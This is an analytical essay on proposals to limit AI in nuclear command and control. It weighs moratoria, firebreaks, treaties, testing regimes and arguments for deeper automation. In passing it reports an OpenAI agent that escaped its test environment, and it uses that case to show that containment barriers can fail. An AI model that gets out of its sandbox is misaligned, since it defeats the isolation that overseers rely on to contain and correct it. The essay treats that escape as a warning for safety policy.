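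Kimball reviewed official responses in July 2026 and did not mention any state that had proposed a moratorium. A diplomat may have suggested one, but none of the P5 has publicly adopted that position. In its report to the 2026 conference, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" when informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. This promise does not rule out installing a language model.

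### Firebreaks

The Firebreaks project looks for ways to make AI safer in nuclear operations without excluding it entirely. In its project description, the European Leadership Network (ELN) calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot" and argues that specific measures are urgent because military leaders want to adopt AI faster. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funds the work. The ELN will contribute mainly to the second phase, when it will use its European contacts to find experts on nuclear-armed states other than the United States.

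Kimball's example of a possible firebreak is to have no physical connection between the algorithms that assist early warning and the authority to launch weapons. A fault in the warning software then could not trigger a launch directly, and inspectors would find it easier to confirm that there is no connection than to check a neural network's reasoning.

This would not have helped in Saltini's Taipei scenario, where a human operator assessed the false warning and people decided to counterattack. The error reached the decision-makers through a person, as it normally would with a human in the loop. Another firebreak would have to keep people from believing the false information, for example by requiring confirmation from an independent sensor before anyone could describe an attack as confirmed. A moratorium on neural networks would have removed the faulty detector, although the software in its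 place could also have produced a false alarm.

### The Rome Declaration and Gryazin's response

In July 2026, Nobel laureates and other experts met near Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports more than 200 participants, including AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On 16 July they issued the Rome Declaration, published as *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026). It calls for a treaty prohibiting "the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.

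The laureates are more ambitious than Saltini in that a treaty would legally bind the states that joined it, while Saltini asked only for an agreed halt. But they do not define "reckless", and every government will consider its own use of AI careful. The declaration links the prohibition to maintaining meaningful human control. On a narrow reading of the prohibition, a language model could draft all the president's options as long as he made the final choice. On a broad reading, installing any model that still hallucinates would be reckless, and if negotiators chose that reading, the treaty could contain something close to Saltini's halt.

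The participants repeatedly discussed how to define meaningful human control, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. A similar assembly in Chicago a year earlier had considered more concrete measures. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) lists two-person rules, which require two people to approve an action, among the subjects discussed.

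Gryazin responded to the declaration in his commentary for the European Leadership Network on 27 July. He thinks the proposed treaty "deserves serious consideration" but will take time to negotiate. He wants states to adopt confidence-building measures while they negotiate. These are practical steps to make their intentions clearer to one another. He doesn't ask them to stop installing AI in the meantime.

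Gryazin's model is the Vienna Document of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), under which states exchange military information, announce major military activities in advance and consult when tensions rise. An equivalent for AI could begin with voluntary exchanges about each state's principles for human control, alongside the exercise notices and incident procedures he recommends. He also wants the P5 to discuss how officers should treat AI-generated assessments in warning systems. Those discussions would address the ELN's original concern more directly than exercise notices.

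Voluntary exchanges avoid some of the problems of a moratorium, since states could begin them without agreeing on a definition of high-risk AI or revealing their software. States might also learn enough about one another's practices to write a better treaty. But such measures work only as long as governments choose to use them. In February 2022, Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document to ask Russia about its troops near the border. Russia reportedly did not answer, and it invaded later that month.

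Gryazin cites the OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment to argue that governments cannot rely on assurances alone about how a model will behave. He therefore wants several layers of firebreaks.

The incident also exposes a weakness in firebreaks, because the test environment was itself supposed to contain the agent. Several independent barriers would be harder to get past than one, and a nuclear command system should have better isolation than a commercial test. But engineers can misjudge how well they have isolated a model, and a state avoids that risk by keeping the model out of the system altogether.

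## How other analysts judge the case

Few people have published direct responses to the ELN texts. The main responses are a panel discussion in Vienna, a question in the British parliament and some citations in later research. Most of the judgements below come from analysts who studied the same problem separately, rather than in response to the ELN texts.

### Direct responses

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) and the ELN held a public discussion of Saltini's 2023 report on 21 March 2024. VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024) summarises the discussion. The event was closer to a launch than a review, since the ELN co-hosted it and the speakers presented the report's findings. Saltini again called for a moratorium on AI in critical NC3 functions, this time until states had both agreed on a risk framework and rigorously evaluated it. The summary does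 not record whether the other speakers supported her.

Other analysts did not go as far as recommending a halt. Fei Su of SIPRI pointed out that there are no benchmarks for how much AI is acceptable in NC3, or for which uses a rival might see as escalatory. Oleg Shakirov, who presented the Russian debate, wanted the P5 to write a shared glossary. Héloïse Fayet of the French Institute of International Relations said that French think-tank experts agree France should not put AI into its NC3, while officials consider the technology too new to judge. The French experts' view comes closest to supporting a halt, but it applies only to France and does not depend on what France's rivals do.

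Some participants objected that a map of the risks only shows them at one point in time. Saltini replied that risk metrics can be applied to future uses of AI as well as current ones. They can, but assessors would still have to repeat the assessment whenever a model changes. If 20 NC3 components contained AI and each were updated twice a year, there would be 40 reassessments a year, most of them on classified systems.

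Saltini's 2025 brief prompted a written question in the House of Lords within weeks, according to Pashby (2025) in *Potentially ‘catastrophic’ use of AI in nuke systems*, an article for the British news site the Canary. Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked who was working on AI in nuclear command and whether the government had commissioned research on high-risk applications. The minister, Lord Coaker, replied that research on the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. He promised human political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which neither confirms nor rules out such use.

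West found the brief very useful but the answer unconvincing. He wanted to know who was responsible for setting the ground rules, but did not ask for a halt. Sophie Bolt of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament asked how far a prime minister's decision would depend on information from AI. That dependence is also Saltini's main objection to promises of human control. These reactions show that the brief influenced a parliamentary debate, but they are not an expert test of its technical claims.

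Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, the SIPRI report mentioned earlier, cite Saltini's 2023 report on where states might use AI in NC3. They suggest that nuclear-armed states approach limits by identifying the attributes of AI systems they find destabilising and beginning with goals that are easy to achieve. That could eventually produce a prohibition, but it would be based on the states' own worries rather than on a class of model. They doubt that language models can give sound advice in a fast, high-stakes crisis. They also write that the shortage of data on nuclear crises "compels reliance on large language models". This does not follow, because a government without enough data can decide not to use a model at all. Language models are trained on a great deal of theory about nuclear war, but this does not supply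 the missing cases.

### Testing instead of a halt

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo on risk assessment, written by a fellow in the organisation's AI safety programme, shares much of Saltini's diagnosis. The memo lists false outputs, excessive trust and cyber attack as the main technical concerns, and accepts that keeping a human in the loop does not resolve them. It recommends a standard American procedure for assessing each proposed use. Testers would measure how often a model makes things up on realistic, possibly classified data. They would also observe operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and stage attacks on the model and its users together.

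The United States could adopt this procedure without negotiating with anyone, which is its main advantage over a moratorium. But the memo does not propose a pass mark, so it is unclear what result would keep a model out of NC3. The memo would also put STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office in charge of applying the procedure. STRATCOM knows the operational conditions best, but it has told Congress that it wants more AI, so an assessor with no stake in adoption would be more credible.

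The Federation of American Scientists held its first meeting on AI and nuclear command in February 2025. Participants knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3. They also thought much of the American system was too old to run modern AI, which gave the government time to decide where it wanted AI before designing the replacements. This slightly weakens the case for an urgent halt in the United States, but it isn't evidence about other countries.

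The report on the meeting recommends comparing any AI proposal with alternatives such as a change of doctrine, a reorganisation or simpler technology. This is a good, demanding test. For a system meant to give the president two more minutes, the alternatives would include the better telephone procedures and delayed retaliation discussed earlier. Saltini's framework scores the danger of a use but does not assess whether the use is needed.

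The participants disagreed about who would trust AI too much. Some expected national leaders to be cautious because they are generally older, while others thought leaders were often keener on AI than their subordinates. If the second group is right, the ELN may be wrong to focus its concern on younger staff.

A second meeting, in February 2026, had more than 60 participants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a general certificate of quality would be of little use. It recommends testing the people and the model as a team.

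Testing models without the officers who check their work can favor the worse system. Suppose one model is wrong in 1% of its assessments but writes so clumsily that officers catch nine in ten of its errors. A second model is wrong in only 0.5%, but it writes so well that officers catch only half. Officers would then miss one error per 1,000 assessments from the first model and one per 400 from the second.

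The 2026 report also warns of "function creep". A tool that summarises maintenance logs might later summarise the readiness of the force, and later still help draft options for using that force, without anyone having decided that a language model should advise on nuclear use. The report proposes a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before each such step. Saltini's ratings would need a similar rule, because a low rating for the first use would not apply to the third.

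The report presents these measures as options for discussion, and individual participants have not necessarily endorsed them. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, funded both meetings. Neither meeting's recommendations include a general halt to AI in NC3, but both sets would keep AI away from launch authority.

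### A limited role in early warning

Marion Messmer of Chatham House is more hopeful about early warning. She argues that a model can recognise patterns faster than people can and analyse the data more fully, which might give leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis. She also sees promise in using AI to verify arms control treaties.

Yet Messmer describes a nuclear crisis as having all the elements of a situation that AI cannot handle, since it is rare, depends on the history and strategic culture of the states involved, and has left little training data. Her two positions are compatible if the model only detects launches, because real launches, unlike nuclear crises, have left plenty of data. Working out why a government has moved its missiles requires the context that she thinks a model lacks. Her hopes therefore suit a sensor tool better than a language model that explains what an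 adversary intends.

She doubts people's ability to check even a limited tool. Besides the Patriot accidents, she mentions Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets. It reportedly had a high error rate, and its operators reportedly lacked the time to verify its recommendations. An early-warning model would have to leave officers enough time to verify its warnings.

Messmer's diplomatic proposal is much narrower than a moratorium. She would like all nuclear-armed states to join the American and Chinese presidents in keeping AI out of launch decisions, or to make separate statements if a joint one is too difficult. Such promises would still allow AI in early warning, as she intends, but like the American-Chinese statement, they would not cover the advice a leader receives.

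### Judging each function separately

Jack Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association, thinks the debate focuses too much on the launch order. Automated launch is an obvious danger and relatively easy to prohibit. He is more worried about errors that spread through many connected systems before they reach a leader. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many systems outside NC3 feed information into NC3. If a briefing relied on ten AI-processed inputs, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one serious error would be nearly 10%.

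Shanahan agrees with the ELN papers about language models. Even the most advanced ones, he writes, are "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options, a position Gryazin later took too. He also warns about AI agents in particular, which can act across several systems without a person directing each step, because it is easier to give an agent a task than to enforce every limit on what it may do.

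Shanahan disagrees with Saltini about what to do first. He wants to study AI's indirect effects, "not to halt AI adoption," and then prohibit uses wherever the cumulative risk turns out to be too great. But adoption would continue during the study. Shanahan himself expects AI to spread through the systems around NC3, and a tool will be harder to remove once staff depend on it.

One of his factual claims is doubtful. He said in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. That same month, Mishra and Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank in California, described narrow AI already in use there and quoted STRATCOM as wanting to adopt more. The disagreement is probably about whether older, rule-based warning software counts as AI.

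Mishra and Reiner's primer is mainly a guide to these distinctions. They note that planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, a standard that current language models fail. But they also expect AI to draw up and compare courses of action in seconds within four or five years, and they count shorter decision cycles among the likely military advantages. Shorter cycles could be a disadvantage in a nuclear crisis. Mishra and Reiner do not settle whether future systems should meet the old standard or planners should relax it.

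The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is not a fully independent check on the ELN's case. Saltini now advises the institute on AI and nuclear weapons, and its *Q&A* on its 2025 workshop credits her, Mishra and Reiner with a companion primer on NC3. Shanahan's article shows less sign of the ELN's influence. One of its endnotes gives nine examples of earlier work on AI and nuclear weapons, none of them published by the ELN.

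### Generative AI as a source of persuasive scenarios

James Johnson of the University of Aberdeen makes the argument most specific to generative AI. In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, he is less concerned about false facts than about convincing stories about the future. Planners have always imagined crises to prepare for surprises. A generative model can produce such scenarios continuously, in vivid detail and with probabilities attached, so leaders may mistake a scenario they were meant to explore for a forecast. Johnson calls this "synthetic foresight" and describes three ways it could destabilise a crisis.

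- **Unlikely disasters begin to seem normal.** A model might repeatedly simulate a Chinese nuclear response to American naval activity near Taiwan. After enough repetitions, staff may plan for it as the expected outcome, although nothing has made it more likely.
- **Ambiguous acts look hostile.** When Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in 2025, it calibrated the strike to avoid casualties. Johnson thinks human analysts could recognise this as restraint, while a model might have classified it simply as aggression.
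- **Predictions help to cause what they predict.** One side raises its alert level because a model forecasts escalation. The other side's model interprets the alert as preparation for an attack, and both governments then have real evidence that their forecasts were correct.

The third mechanism is the most important because it can occur even when the model doesn't hallucinate and follows its instructions. Every sentence in a scenario could be plausible and every reported movement real. Checking the output against satellite images would not help, since the images would show that the adversary had raised its alert.

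Johnson's evidence is weaker than his theory. He illustrates the mechanisms with fictional crises developed with the help of language models, which show that the mechanisms are conceivable but not how often they would occur. The Iranian example is also a guess about what a model would have produced. The arms races of the Cold War showed that worst-case planning can trap governments without generative AI, so his case depends on whether vivid, machine-written scenarios persuade officials more than those written by their own staff. Researchers could test this by giving officers identical scenarios with different labels.

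He also acknowledges contrary evidence. In a 2024 Carnegie Endowment war game about Taiwan, leaders delayed their decisions to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Johnson fears that such caution could raise tensions because commanders need speed. Gryazin, who wants governments to put time back into nuclear decisions, might well welcome it. Delay is dangerous when forces are trying to survive an attack but useful when a leader is considering whether to begin one.

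Others expect generative AI to improve thinking about crises. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an analysis for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, presents AI's main effect as helping people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. The same tool could improve or worsen their thinking, depending on how they use it. Staff who ask a model for ten ways a crisis could end peacefully will learn different things from staff who ask only how it could go wrong.

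Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, borrows the psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between flexible thinkers, who revise their estimates, and rigid ones, who apply a single doctrine. He suggests that these two kinds of leader would handle identical advice from a machine very differently. If so, a government could test a system thoroughly with one president and learn little about how it would affect the next.

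### A sceptic of the whole debate

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) dismisses efforts to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as "purely symbolic". It argues that people who reach the top of a government have great confidence in their own judgement, so neither democratic nor authoritarian leaders would hand over the most important decision of their lives to AI. It also reports that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions.

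This is a good argument against the idea that a president would obey a machine. It is weaker against the concern in the ELN papers that a leader could make his own decision based on faulty information. Self-confidence may even increase that risk, since participants in both ELN projects saw people accept AI outputs that agreed with them. A secret nuclear project would also be unlikely to appear in published requests for proposals.

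The commentary recommends controlling hypersonic weapons instead, because they could cut the time for a decision to under ten minutes. These gliders fly lower than ballistic missiles and can steer around radars, but they usually launch on a large rocket whose exhaust satellites can detect. In a long-range attack, they would therefore mainly shorten the time between radar confirmation and impact. This loss is serious because radar is the independent second source, and having less time to use it makes a satellite-based AI system harder to check. Limits on hypersonic weapons and limits on AI in early warning would both protect this time.

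### The case for deeper automation

In a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, makes a careful case for using more AI. He compares AI with existing procedures, which also fail, rather than with a perfect system.

American missile warning systems already use highly automated processing of infrared and radar data. Long thinks AI could compare new signals with records of past launches and quickly add intelligence about an adversary's readiness or submarine patrols. He judges the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with the existing risk. He may be right, but he gives no figures, and past launches are a poor guide to a mass attack.

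Adding the patrol reports can also lead an officer to count the same evidence twice. In the earlier sensor example, an alarm in peacetime had about a 1% chance of being real. If unusual submarine patrols make an attack ten times as likely, that chance rises to about 9%. But if the AI's assessment already includes the patrols, and an officer who has read the same patrol report adjusts for them again, he will arrive at about 50%. To prevent this, the system would have to show him which evidence it had already counted.

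Long imagines presidential decision-making changing in small steps. The president now has a printed binder of reference material, the Black Book. The same pages could go on a tablet, then gain three-dimensional displays and links to databases. Later the software might offer information the president seemed to want but had not requested, and finally recommend courses of action. In his view, each step is potentially reasonable, though each probably adds risk. Saltini's objections hardly apply to the tablet, but they begin to matter when the software selects what the president sees, because the president cannot notice what it leaves out.

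Long is most positive about logistics, maintenance and planning. He also thinks AI could reassign missiles during a war if some failed at launch, which might let a state keep fewer weapons. For example, suppose 100 targets each need one missile and 10% of missiles fail to launch. Assigning two missiles to every target would take 200, while a force that could replace failures as they happened would need only about 120 to be almost certain of covering them all. Long still places giving AI the freedom to redesign an attack at the risky end of his scale. Much of the work of reassigning missiles is a matching problem that conventional software can solve, so the benefit does not depend on a language model.

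He explains why automated launch might attract some governments, though he does not advocate it. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that, once activated, could enable a nuclear launch under certain conditions without further action by the leadership. Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers with the decision to launch. A ruler with the same fears might want an AI imitation of himself to retaliate after his death. Nobody could test how faithful the imitation was, since he would never have made such a decision.

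The American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went further in their 2019 essay *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They feared that fast and stealthy weapons would leave a president too little time to respond, and suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct nuclear forces according to decisions made in advance. The best argument for this is that a person would still decide, but earlier and more calmly. An enemy could gain nothing by killing or rushing the president. A leader certain of retaliation might also feel less need to act on a doubtful warning.

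The last advantage disappears if the machine itself acts on warnings. By most accounts, Perimetr checked for signs of nuclear explosions, so a satellite's mistake would not have been enough to trigger it. A system built to respond before incoming missiles land could not wait for those signs. In the earlier event tree, removing the officers and the leader would raise the annual risk of accidental launch from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Designers would need to make the technical checks a thousand times better to compensate. Long points out that states can prepare for the loss of a leader by arranging a clear succession or delegating authority to commanders, and the United States has at times done both.

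### Where these analysts agree with the ELN and where they part

| Question | ELN authors | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Are today's language models fit to advise on nuclear use? | No | Shanahan agrees, and Su and colleagues report serious doubts. Long accepts AI advice in principle but urges great caution. |
| Could AI make early warning safer? | Perhaps, if it is narrow and has an independent check | Messmer and Long are more hopeful. |
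| Does a human in the loop solve the problem? | No | Shanahan and the Federation of American Scientists agree. AI Frontiers thinks leaders will keep control anyway. |
| What should governments do before they have good evidence? | Saltini proposed a halt in 2023 and thresholds in 2025. Gryazin wants confidence-building measures. | Most would test and study each use, while ruling out automated launch. |

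Many analysts share the ELN's technical diagnosis. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, written for a research school in Singapore, also see possible efficiency gains alongside severe risks to nuclear decisions. But these analysts are less independent of one another than the number of publications suggests. Su spoke on the ELN's panel and later co-wrote the SIPRI report, Saltini works with the IST, and several of them rely on the same 1983 false alarm and the same few war games with language models.

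The sharpest disagreement is over high-risk models that nobody has thoroughly tested. The halt Saltini proposed in 2023 would keep them out of NC3, while Shanahan's approach might let them in. The Federation of American Scientists' recommendations fall between the two. They would let governments experiment with maintenance and logistics immediately but require new tests and authorisation before a tool moved closer to a nuclear decision.
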